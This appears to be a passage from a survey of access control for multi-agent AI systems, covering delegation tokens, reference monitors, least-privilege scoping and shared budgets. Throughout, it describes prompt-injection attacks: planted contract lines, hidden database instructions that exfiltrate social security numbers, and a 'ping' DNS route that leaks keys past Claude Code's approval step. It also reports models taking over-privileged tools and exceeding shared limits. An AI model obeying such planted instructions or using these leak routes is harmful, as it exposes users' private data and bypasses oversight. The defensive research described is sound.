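*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, March 2026) proposes combining offline narrowing with binding, using tokens that list which tools an agent may call and with which values. In the main example, an orchestrator gets a one-hour token that lets it pass on, but not use, the rights to search an index and to read any file in a data folder. It gives a sub-agent a half-hour token to read a single report. The orchestrator signs the new token with its own private key and includes a hash of its own token, so nobody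 can later attach the new token to a different parent. A service that knows the issuer's public key can check the whole chain without contacting anyone.

The main rule is

C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

where C is the set of all calls, each a tool with its values, that a token permits. The child must also expire no later than the parent and stay within a limit on the length of the chain.

In a macaroon, a child token is the parent token plus a caveat (an added restriction), so a holder cannot write a wider child. In Niyikiza's design, the child token is a fresh list of rights. A dishonest holder can write and sign a wider list, so the service must compare the child's list with the parent's and reject the chain if the child's is wider. If the service compares them incorrectly, it gives no protection against widening.

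The comparison is easy to get wrong. Suppose the assistant may send mail to anyone except Lena and the supplier. A child token that allows anyone except Lena is wider, because it also permits mail to the supplier, but its shorter list of exceptions makes it look narrower. The March version therefore rejects every change to a negated condition, including changes that narrow it. It also rejects any change to a regular expression, a formula that describes a pattern of text, unless the new token replaces it with one exact value that matches. An honest assistant may therefore have to ask the issuer for a token even when it is plainly narrower than the one it holds. In June, Niyikiza was still working on a formal verification of the comparison rules.

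For each call, the agent also signs the tool's name, the exact values and the time. Under the recommended settings, someone who captures this proof can reuse it for about a minute, so services have to record the proofs they receive for actions that can't be undone, such as sending mail. This stops a copied request from working twice, but the agent can always sign a new one. A token can limit Mara's sender to writing to Ben but not to sending one message, so the mail server, or the code in front of it, has to count the messages.

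The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF says drafts should be cited only as work in progress. The "Standards Track" label on the first page is the status the author intends for the document. Drafts last at most six months, and the June version, which replaced the one from March, expires on 17 December 2026 unless a newer one replaces it. The IETF lists it as an individual's draft and has not placed it in any of its publication streams. Niyikiza has asked the OAuth working group to review it and to say whether the problem is within the group's scope. By comparison, token exchange went through public review, and the IETF's steering group approved it.

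The design is also still changing. In March, Niyikiza required separate kinds of token for delegating and for calling tools, with different keys. The June version has one kind of token and only recommends separate keys. *Agent Delegation Chain*, from September, takes the same approach, and the plan is to merge the two. Niyikiza works for Tenuo, which built the reference implementation, so outside reviews of the comparison rules would be especially valuable.

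### DelegateGuard

DelegateGuard applies similar rules inside a single agent system. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a reference monitor that keeps all grants in a table of its own. Agents receive only unforgeable identifiers that point to entries in the table. A grant has seven parts:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

- h is the holder.
- p is the purpose, written as a path such as "supplier-review/send".
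- L is the set of labels on data that the holder may handle.
- O is the set of operations it may perform.
- S is the set of sinks to which it may send data.
- d is the number of further levels of delegation allowed.
- r records whether someone has revoked the grant.

The prototype has no expiry time, though a developer could add one. An agent can create a child grant only if the parent grant is active, its depth is above zero and all of these conditions hold:

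p(child) is within p(parent)

L(child) ⊆ L(parent)

O(child) ⊆ O(parent)

S(child) ⊆ S(parent)

d(child) < d(parent)

One purpose is within another if the two are the same or if the first extends the second's path. The last condition makes every child narrower in at least one respect and ensures that every chain of delegation eventually ends.

Mara's task could use these grants:

| | Assistant | Analyst | Sender |
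|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | supplier-review | supplier-review/analyse | supplier-review/send |
| Labels | this supplier's contracts and customer records; mail thread | the same | the same |
| Operations | read, write, send, delegate | read, write | send |
| Sinks | internal workspace, mail to Ben | internal workspace | mail to Ben |
| Depth | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The sender needs all three labels because the review keeps the labels of its sources. But the sender has no read operation, so it can't open those sources, and the assistant gives it the finished review. These grants don't determine whether Ben should see material from Lena's thread.

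Before each action, the monitor checks the holder, purpose, operation, labels and sink, and confirms that nobody has revoked the grant or any grant above it. The analyst can't mail the customer list because its grant includes neither the operation nor the sink. If the supplier's hidden line tells the analyst to create a helper that can send mail, the monitor blocks the helper's creation. These checks don't limit how many times a grant can be used, so the sender can still mail Ben fifty times.

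The table also assumes that the customer database labels this supplier's records separately. In DelegateGuard, the software that connects a data source attaches the labels. If that software gives every customer record the same label, the grant can't separate the records the analyst needs from the rest. The first grant matters just as much. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested policy errors and found that one unnecessary sink in the first grant let most attacks through.

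### How well DelegateGuard worked

Tran-Truong and colleagues first tested DelegateGuard against 45 attacks across five office tasks, such as summarising a contract or reviewing code. They hid the attacker's instruction in a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. The attacker wanted an agent to send data outside, create a child with too much access or act after its grant was revoked. Each attack had a matching harmless case, in which the agent sent data where the task required. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 harmless actions.

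The monitor passes this test by construction, because every attack is a request that the rules forbid. The result shows that the code follows the rules, as Tran-Truong and colleagues also say. The same applies to a run over 517,401 emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, in which the monitor again made no mistakes. The monitor never reads the text of a message, so using a large archive of real emails tests only whether the software can handle the volume.

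They then gave the 45 attacks to two language models. Qwen2.5-7B tried to carry out 42 of them, and Llama-3.2-3B tried 44. The monitor blocked every attempt, again by construction. The new finding is how often the models obeyed the attacker, but both are small models from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about the models that companies use now.

A harder test used 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agents' access. For example, an agent could claim that secret data had no label, pass the data to another agent through shared memory, or put it in a message to a permitted sink. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with four alternatives: no restrictions, a fixed list of allowed sinks, a system that checks which labels may go to which sinks, and a filter that blocks any message containing the secret. DelegateGuard and the fixed list let through the same three attacks,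 all in the code review task, where the agent's job is to post a public comment. The filter stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five harmless tasks.

DelegateGuard was therefore no better than a fixed list at preventing these leaks. In ten further cases, it blocked actions that the list permitted. In five of them, an agent tried to act after someone had cancelled the task, and in the other five, an agent tried to send the wrong data to an allowed sink.

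The five wrong-data cases depend on honest labels, because the prototype accepts whatever labels the acting agent declares for its data. An agent that declares no labels passes the check, since the empty set is a subset of every set. Tran-Truong and colleagues say that agents must not be able to drop labels, but a developer would have to build the tracking that prevents it.

The most realistic test let agents built on Qwen2.5-7B exchange messages over several turns and try again after a refusal. DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 (84.4%) to nine (20%), and the agents still completed their tasks in all 45 harmless runs. In one case, the model repeated a request the monitor had refused, and the monitor refused it again.

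Data leaked in all nine attacked runs of code review, the only task with a public sink. DelegateGuard stopped every leak in the other 36 attacked runs, which covered four tasks with private sinks. The overall leak rate of 0.20 therefore mostly reflects the choice of tasks, and a benchmark with more public sinks would have produced a higher rate. Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that no monitor can close this gap if it ignores the content and amount of data.

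The multi-turn test compared DelegateGuard only with having no restrictions. In a scripted version without a language model, the fixed list and the label system also reached 0.20. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from checking sinks outside the model, which a much simpler system can do. The stronger argument for DelegateGuard is that it can also control what agents pass on and stop them after a grant is withdrawn. In a smaller check with the agent toolkit LangGraph, which included models with about 70 billion parameters, also from 2024, leak rates were between 0.11 and 0.20. Tran-Truong and colleagues leave tests with frontier models to future work. Such models might resist more of the hidden instructions, but a hijacked one might also be better at leaking data through the sinks it is allowed to use.

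## Who decides how little access a subtask needs?

A monitor that refuses every grant wider than its parent still accepts one nearly as wide. Mara's assistant could give the analyst every permission it holds except the right to delegate further. DelegateGuard would allow this because it compares the new grant with the old one and has no information about what the task requires. Someone still has to decide that the analyst needs one supplier's contracts and no outgoing mail.

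Tran-Truong and colleagues tested what happens when that choice is wrong. They kept the monitor the same, replayed their 45 attacks and 45 harmless actions, and changed only the first grant and the data labels. They tried eleven configurations:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct grant and labels | 0 | 0 |
| One external sink added for convenience | 30 | 0 |
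| The same extra sink, and labels missing | 30 | 0 |
| Purpose too broad, a label that doesn't match the grant, or no permission to send (three configurations) | 0 | 45 |
| Labels missing, extra labels, an extra operation, extra depth, or a wrong label that the grant also uses (five configurations) | 0 | 0 |

With the extra sink, the monitor stopped only the 15 attacks that relied on a revoked grant. If an error blocks people's work, they will notice it the first time they run the task, but an extra sink causes no trouble until an attacker uses it. The five errors that changed nothing may still matter against other attacks, since Tran-Truong and colleagues tested them only against these.

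### The orchestrator's choice

The orchestrator has the reason for each subtask in its context, so it seems the natural one to choose the subtask's access, but by then it has often read outside documents too. If Mara's assistant has opened the poisoned contract, the hidden line can influence both the subtask the assistant writes for the analyst and the access it grants. The monitor only keeps the analyst within the assistant's own access, which includes reading the whole customer database and sending mail to any address.

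Models also take more access than they need when nobody is attacking them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, although a less privileged one would have done the job. Training can reduce this. In a case study from *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), an agent had to judge a reported boundary change using satellite images, survey data and legal documents. After training, it gave each of its three sub-agents a narrower set of tools and files than the untrained model did, and still completed the task. Hidden instructions may still sway a trained orchestrator.

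*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on all sub-agents' access before the orchestrator sees any project files or tool output. The surrounding software bases this ceiling on a prediction of what the task will need. The orchestrator later proposes a grant each time it delegates. If hostile text has misled it by then, it can still give a sub-agent too much access, but nothing above the ceiling.

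### Templates and written rules

A company that reviews suppliers every week can write the grants once, as a template. DelegateGuard's prototype gets its first grants this way. A security team can check the template before anyone uses it, and a hidden line in a contract can't change it. But someone has to foresee the task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts agents with phone apps, whose developers can list permissions in advance because an app does a fixed set of things. An agent learns its task from the user's words, and the task can change along the way.

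General rules cover more tasks but fit each one badly. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, gave an agent 20 tasks involving files and email. With no rules, it completed 14.0 on average over five trials. A rule against changing anything reduced this to zero, because every task required some change. With a rule that allowed everything except deletion, the agent completed 12.2 on average, but the rule didn't stop it from forwarding mail inappropriately.

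Rules can also miss a detail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it ran "ping", a command for testing network connections, without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them to an attacker inside the address lookup that "ping" triggers.

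People can set only the outer limits on access and let software decide the rest. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a maximum level of access for each job role, a classifier that picks a narrower scope for the current task, and a list of forbidden combinations of permissions.

### Deriving the scope from the user's request

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a new policy for every request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer trusts, such as user names, email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails or files. Ordinary code then checks each action against the policy.

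With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks on average, about as many as with the permissive rule. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

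This method suits Mara's sender, because her request names the one message and its recipient. It suits the analyst less well, because Mara never said which sources to use. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants, and that the model can't predict actions that depend on text it isn't allowed to read. For example, if a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the model can't tell from the request alone what access the agent will need.

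*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes treating the request as the authorisation, without separate permissions. In its example, "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase", the permitted amount depends on the balance, so no fixed scope can express it. The permission ends when the task does. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may authorise more than the user intended.

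Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change as the agent learns more. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else. After a tool call, the model decides whether the policy may need changing, without seeing the call's result. Only if it may does the model read the result and propose a new policy, P′. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether

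A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows. If the condition holds, the new policy is no wider than the old one and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, either from a person or from a rule that someone set beforehand.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with instructions planted in the data. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent, 2.5% with the first policy alone and 1.0% with updates. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o, now an old model. How well the approval step works depends on who is approving, and Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by having the system accept every expansion. The solver's check therefore didn't stop anything in this test, and the low rate comes from the policies the model wrote.

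None of these systems can prove that a policy matches the request behind it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines a match as the two agreeing on every authorisation decision, and notes that nobody can check this exactly because ordinary language is ambiguous. Phrases such as "sensitive data" need a definition before a program can enforce them, so even a strict monitor enforces a model's guess at what the request means.

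### Matching scopes to the task

Alternatively, the agent can request scopes and the authorization server can judge whether the task needs them. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, route the user's prompt through a trusted proxy so that the server receives the original words rather than the agent's version. A language model on the server then decides whether each requested tool suits the task.

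They tested this with GPT-4o on synthetic tasks, adding requests for tools that the tasks didn't need:

| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% |
| 3 | 72% | 57% |

The model mostly failed by refusing tools that the agent needed. El Helou and colleagues found that it wrongly withheld access in 78% of three-tool tasks. On a public dataset whose tasks state their steps more explicitly, it approved 86% of the needed tools even when a task required three. A newer model might do better, but vague requests would remain difficult. Sub-agents add another problem, because the analyst works from a subtask that the assistant wrote. If the server compares the analyst's request with Mara's words, it may refuse something the subtask reasonably needs. If it uses the subtask instead, it relies on text from an assistant that may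 have been misled. El Helou and colleagues leave chains of agents to future work.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, work from the agent's plan, which lists the calls it intends to make. Services publish which scopes permit which calls, and several scopes often permit the same one. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 calls. Taking the narrowest scope for each call separately can therefore give a poor total, so MiniScope solves an optimisation problem:

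minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if the agent gets scope v and 0 if it doesn't. Together, the chosen scopes must permit every call in the plan. Each scope is weighted by the number of different calls it permits.

When Zhu and colleagues gave language models the same plans and lists of scopes, the best commercial models of 2025 found the minimum in 70–83% of cases and two open models in 20–34%. MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues also used MiniScope to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their functions needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised only for reading mail but requested permission to change and delete it.

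The minimum depends on how one measures access. Counting calls treats reading a message and deleting one as equal, and it ignores how much data a call can reach. By this measure, a Google scope for reading public events is broader than one for reading events generally, because it permits more calls. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their answer is unique. Two scopes can both be sufficient without either containing the other. If the analyst needs one contract, "this supplier's contracts" and "contracts from 2026" would both cover it, and someone has to decide whether restricting the supplier or the year matters more.

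### Least authority begins with the plan

MiniScope finds the least access a given plan needs, but the plan may need more access than the task does. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey from November, argues that least privilege therefore begins when the agent chooses how to do the task. In its example, an agent can write a report by processing approved records locally or by sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, but the agent could write the report with less access by choosing the first.

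They express the choice as finding a plan π such that

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

where Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve goal g with at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set available under the current grant. If several plans qualify, the agent should weigh how much access and disclosure each requires against its cost and the effort it demands from the user.

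Mara's assistant could write the supplier review with or without the mail thread. Ben is allowed to read the contracts and the customer database, so the assistant needs no extra permission to show him a review based on those two sources. If the review also draws on the thread, the assistant needs permission to disclose Lena's mails to Ben. If Mara's grant doesn't include that permission, the plan that uses the thread fails the condition, even though the assistant can open the thread. The assistant should then leave the thread out, provided the review is still good enough.

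But suppose only the thread records the supplier's late deliveries, and Mara wants them covered. Then no plan can meet the quality requirement within the access granted. Zhou and Zhang would have the system request a limited extension, offer a reduced result, or ask what the user wants. Mara could ask Lena for permission or accept a review without the delivery record.

The condition is only as reliable as the judgement of quality behind it. A model that always rates a review as better when it draws on more data will rule out the plan that needs less access before anyone compares permissions. Zhou and Zhang offer an argument rather than an experiment, but the tendency to choose over-privileged tools suggests that the problem is real. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* attributes that tendency partly to systems that check privilege only when the agent acts, so the planner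 has no information about which plans need more access.

### When a correct policy becomes a coarse token

A well-chosen limit on access can still be lost before it reaches the service that enforces it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a token that means only "may send mail". The mail service checks the token properly but would let the agent send any message to anyone. Mara's sender would have the same problem if the system replaced "send the finished review to Ben" with a standard mail scope.

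Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

where P is the approved policy, M(P) is the set of tokens and checks that implement it, and E gives the effects they allow. The function α translates those effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. A mail to Bob is an effect that the coarse token allows and the policy doesn't, so the requirement fails. The remedy is to put the recipient and content into the service's checks, or to enforce them before the request reaches the service, as a mail gate that accepts only Ben's address does for the recipient.

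The meaning of a user's request can also be lost when a model first writes the policy. In one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's examples, the user asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The resulting rule requires a company address as the recipient and the word "urgent" in the subject line. An agent could satisfy it by adding "urgent" to the subject line of any message sent to a company address.

Tools can change too. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may start forwarding data to another company while its name and inputs stay the same, so a previously accurate policy no longer describes what a call does. They suggest giving each tool a description of its effects, which developers would have to keep up to date.

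### Exploring before the need is known

An assistant often can't tell whether the mail thread matters until it has looked. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting access in stages. Mara could first let the assistant see file titles, database fields and the thread's subject line, then have it choose a plan and ask separately for anything more.

Even a first look may expose the assistant to hostile text. Tsai and Bagdasarian trust file names and email addresses in their prototype, but acknowledge that an address could contain malicious instructions. One precaution is to give the exploring agent no way to send data out, so that a hidden instruction can at most produce a bad plan or a request for more access. A check like Progent's can then refer any expansion of access to someone who hasn't read the same text. When the user knows that instructions will come from a document, such as a manager's task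 list, Zhou and Zhang would let the user authorise in advance a limited set of actions that the document may call for.

Staged grants also tend to accumulate, as permissions do in MCP's growing tokens. MiniScope lets users approve a permission once, for the session, or permanently, and discards session permissions when the session ends. A sub-agent's extra access could likewise end when its subtask does.

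### Asking the user

Users know best what they want, and several of these systems rely on that. MiniScope's solver would compute permissions for a poisoned plan just as it would for any other. In Zhu and colleagues' example, an email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds this step to its plan. MiniScope then prompts the user for permission to delete mail, and the attack fails only if the user refuses.

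Frequent questions wear people down until they approve without reading. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests and found that MiniScope asked for confirmation in 18% to 60% of cases, depending on the type of user. A simulated security-conscious user answered a quarter as many questions as with a system that asked separately about every kind of call. Simulated users who always chose "Always allow" soon faced no more questions, but the agent then held every permission it had ever requested. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of policy updates in their AgentDojo tests needed approval, but this can't be compared with MiniScope's rate because it counts updates, not requests. Neither test used real people, so neither measured how often a tired user would approve something harmful.

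Zhou and Zhang propose reusing an approval while its conditions still hold and grouping related actions into one question. If Mara has approved sending the review to Ben, the sender shouldn't ask again just because sending it takes two calls. They also want the question to mention any plan that needs less access. But grouping makes each approval cover more actions, so a mistaken one does more damage.

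Tran-Truong and colleagues would require confirmation from the user, or an organisational rule, before any new external sink is added to a grant. In their test, an extra sink was the only error that let attacks through. Mara can also make this decision without knowing anything about scopes, because she only has to judge whether her data should go to a particular address.

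## Can permissions that are safe one by one be unsafe together?

Narrowing a grant limits what each sub-agent may do, but it doesn't limit what several sub-agents do between them. If every child's set of permitted calls lies within its parent's, then

C(child₁) ∪ C(child₂) ⊆ C(parent)

Together, the children can't make any kind of call that the parent couldn't. But a set of permissions doesn't record how often agents use each one, or what data passes between agents. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proves that, under rules of this kind, every protected effect falls within a limit the user chose. It adds that the theorem doesn't rule out information flowing between separately permitted effects.

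### One item, bought twice

Zhou and Zhang describe a parent agent that is allowed to buy one item and delegates to two buying agents, granting each permission to buy one item. Neither grant is wider than the parent's, and each agent stays within its own limit, but together they buy two items. A monitor that compares each request with the grant it was made under approves both purchases.

Agents can exceed a shared limit even when they are told about it. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave a team of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) a task with a shared limit of 20 command runs. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials, using about three times as many runs as allowed. When Heng showed the agents a live count, they still exceeded the limit in four of five trials. When the software around the models kept the count and refused the 21st run, every trial stopped at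 exactly 20, and average progress on the task didn't fall. Five trials are few, and the stop at 20 follows from the design, but the failure of the live count suggests that showing agents their usage doesn't replace enforcing the limit.

The usual remedy is a ledger that all the agents share. Before buying, an agent asks the ledger to reserve one item. The ledger checks the remaining amount and makes the reservation in a single indivisible step, so two agents can't both find one item left and both take it. After the purchase, the ledger marks the reserved item as committed. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that this always preserves

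reserved + committed ≤ B

where B is the task's budget. The ledger accepts a reservation only if the total stays within B, and completing a purchase just moves an item from one column to the other. The number of sub-agents makes no difference. A ledger of this kind could also hold Mara's sender to one message, which DelegateGuard's grants can't do.

The guarantee holds only within a single task. If Mara starts two tasks with a budget of one item each, she can still end up with two items. *Access Control for Agentic AI* therefore suggests giving each user a rolling budget shared by all of their tasks.

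### When an agent tries again

Suppose a buying agent places an order and gets no reply. The order may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. Programs usually handle this by attaching the same identifier to every attempt. A shop that supports these identifiers recognises the repeat and doesn't fill the order twice.

A duplicate check works when fixed code repeats a request with the same identifier. After a timeout, a language model may make a new plan instead. Zhou and Zhang note that it may change the details, split the order or switch to another tool. The new request then has a new identifier, so the check treats it as a new order. If the agent has switched to another shop, that shop has no record of the first order.

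A shared ledger can catch the second order, but only if it keeps the first reservation. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show what happens otherwise. Agents A and B share a budget of two payments and get one each:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends a payment request, but the response is lost.
3. The software controlling A assumes that the payment failed and refunds A's unit to the parent.
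4. B receives the refunded unit and spends it.
5. A's original payment goes through, making three payments in all.

Waiting longer before the refund doesn't solve this, because a payment that never happened looks the same as one whose confirmation is late. Zhu and Wang keep the unit charged until the payment service proves either that the payment happened or that it didn't and no longer can. If no proof ever arrives, nobody can use the unit again.

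Under this rule, the budget is already used up if an agent replans and tries to order a second item. But the ledger limits only the total. If Mara allowed two different items, an agent could still buy the first one twice, so identifiers are still useful for detecting exact repeats.

Zhu and Wang assume in their proofs that agents can't bypass the gateway that makes payments. They also assume that the gateway recognises repeated requests, enforces a maximum charge and reports outcomes truthfully. They checked the protocol with model-checking software and simulated crashes, but not with language models or in a working business.

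### Reading and sending

Mara's analyst can read the customer database but not send mail, and her sender can send mail but not read the database. The review links these two permissions, because the sender will mail whatever a hijacked analyst copies into it. The monitor detects only a permitted read, a permitted write to the workspace and a permitted message. Even if the sender is allowed to write only to Ben, the analyst could copy passages into the review from Lena's mails, which Ben isn't allowed to read. Shared memory can carry data between agents in the same way, as in some of the attacks on DelegateGuard.

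In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement with access control. An orchestrator directed a database agent and a notification agent that could send email. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when working for a privileged user. The attacker was not a privileged user but could add text to the public table, and hid instructions there.

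The attack began when a privileged user asked an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent read the hidden text, fetched the numbers and told the orchestrator to have them sent to the attacker. The orchestrator passed the instruction to the notification agent, which sent the email. Each agent used only access it legitimately had.

Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials for each of five models from 2025. The table gives the average number of questions per successful theft, with ranges across three database sizes:

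| Model, used for all agents | Attacker knew the database layout | Attacker didn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no thefts | no thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no thefts | no thefts |

Claude Sonnet 4 was less secure when it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, with one successful theft for every 6 to 16 questions. The database agent had reworded the hidden instruction, so the orchestrator couldn't recognise it as an attack. Using a more secure model as the orchestrator therefore doesn't make up for a sub-agent that passes on hidden instructions.

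The access control in this test restricted what agents could read but not where they could send it, so the notification agent could email any address. A list of permitted recipients would have stopped these emails. It wouldn't have helped in another version of the test, where the attacker told the database agent to copy the private data into the public table. Even Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes did this. Naik and colleagues recommend monitoring every message between agents and checking text before it enters a database.

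### What agents tell each other without an attacker

Agents also share too much when nobody is attacking them. For *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) designed 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work and ran them on five models from 2024. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, such as a diagnosis or an account number, but the task needed only three. They counted a leak whenever an unneeded field appeared in the output, a message between agents or shared memory. In each of the 4,979 usable traces, they compared a single agent with a coordinator and a worker on the same task.

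| Where the leak appeared | Single agent | Coordinator and worker |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | (not applicable) | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | (not applicable) | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Dividing the work among agents reduced leaks in the final output but increased leaks overall. In 41.7% of traces, data leaked internally but not in the output. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this figure as the share of violations that an audit of outputs would miss. These traces make up about 60% of those that leaked. Attacks made little difference, since messages leaked in 69.3% of traces with no attack and 66.3% with the strongest kind of attack.

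In most of these leaks, agents in the same system overshare with each other, and outsiders don't necessarily see the data. The leaks matter because a hijacked sender then has more data to send. In a smaller test with 120 scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues filtered the messages and shared memory and reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in scenarios where the agents needed to share data. The filter used the benchmark's expert-checked list of permitted fields, and someone would have to write such a list for Mara's task.

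### Rules over the history of actions

A monitor can also take earlier actions into account. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, keeps one history for a whole session, outside the models, and applies it to the orchestrator and all its sub-agents. Each agent's grant has the form

S = (R, A, D, X)

where R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the pairs of action types that must not both occur in the session. When an agent delegates, R, A and D can only shrink, and X can only grow. If X forbids combining a confidential read with an external message, the monitor refuses the sender's external mail once the analyst has read the database, although the sender has read nothing itself.

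Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can then produce a forbidden outcome, on three assumptions:

- X contains at least one pair that each forbidden outcome requires.
- The monitor decides on requests one at a time. If it checked a read and a send simultaneously, neither check would find the other action in the history.
- X stays the same throughout the session.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections, a complete list of pairs blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. The complete list still failed to block 60.4% of another group of attacks, which needed only one permitted action to do harm.

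Muruaga also simulated a fully hijacked model by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into tasks from AgentDojo. Depending on the type of task, 75–100% of attempts to send data out succeeded without the monitor, and none succeeded with it. But the monitor also reduced the share of users' tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions and by 13.9 when the monitor refused them all.

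Mara's task partly explains that drawback. Muruaga found that an attacker could get around the forbidden pairs by reading data, writing it to a file and then sending it internally, so a longer rule forbids that sequence. But the analyst and the sender have to follow the same sequence to get the review to Ben. The rule would block them, because the user's declared purpose can switch off a forbidden pair but not a longer rule. Mara's company could leave the rule out, but then the monitor couldn't distinguish the review from a copy of the customer list, because its history contains only types of action.

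*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* uses a broader rule, under which one session may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. Sub-agents inherit the session's history, so the rule still applies when the work is divided among them. Mara's task breaks it by combining the supplier's contracts, the customer database and outgoing mail. She could use separate sessions, but an attacker could too. In Muruaga's tests, an attack that read data in one session and sent it out in another succeeded.

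### Ceilings for a whole task

Bounded Agents also sets six limits for each session, including limits on the number of irreversible actions and the cost of computing. Muruaga proves that a sub-agent can never reach more resources than its parent. Limiting the combined total for two sub-agents of the same parent also requires a shared counter, because the theorem covers only a single chain of delegation.

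*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) builds such a counter into a runtime, the software that runs the agents. It counts each action against the budgets of the agent that performs it and every agent above it, so the analyst and the sender both draw on the assistant's budget. The operator can also set a ceiling for the task, which sub-agents inherit or narrow. An action must fall within both the agent's own permissions and this ceiling.

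Before an agent acts in an outside system, the runtime records the intended action and reserves as much of the budget as the action could use. It then sends the request and replaces the reserved amount with the amount actually used. If a crash leaves the outcome unknown, the full reserved amount counts as used and the runtime doesn't repeat the action. Messages between agents also keep their labels, so the analyst can't remove a restriction by passing data to the sender.

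Zhang calls the result "not an exactly-once theorem", because an outside service can still carry out a request twice. The budgets limit tool calls, data volume and computing time, but not spending. The guarantees also depend on the operating system, the database, the connections to outside services and the people who approve requests. In small tests by its developer, the runtime allowed no unauthorised effects and refused nothing it should have allowed across 33 scripted tasks. It also passed all 12 runs of its main workflow test with a live model.

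### Shared records and separate organisations

With a central record, agents must wait for a check before they act. In Bounded Agents, 99% of checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds, but Muruaga measured this on an otherwise idle machine, without network delays or many agents making requests at once. Outages may be a bigger problem, since the monitor blocks every action when it can't reach its log.

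If someone divides the budget beforehand, agents don't have to ask each time. Heng's team could have split its 20 runs into shares of seven, seven and six. Each agent could then have used its share without contacting the others, but one might have run out while another had runs left over. A single item can't be divided. Zhu and Wang prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, because if two agents that have lost contact can both spend the same unit, both may spend it. Moving an unused share to another agent may therefore require contact.

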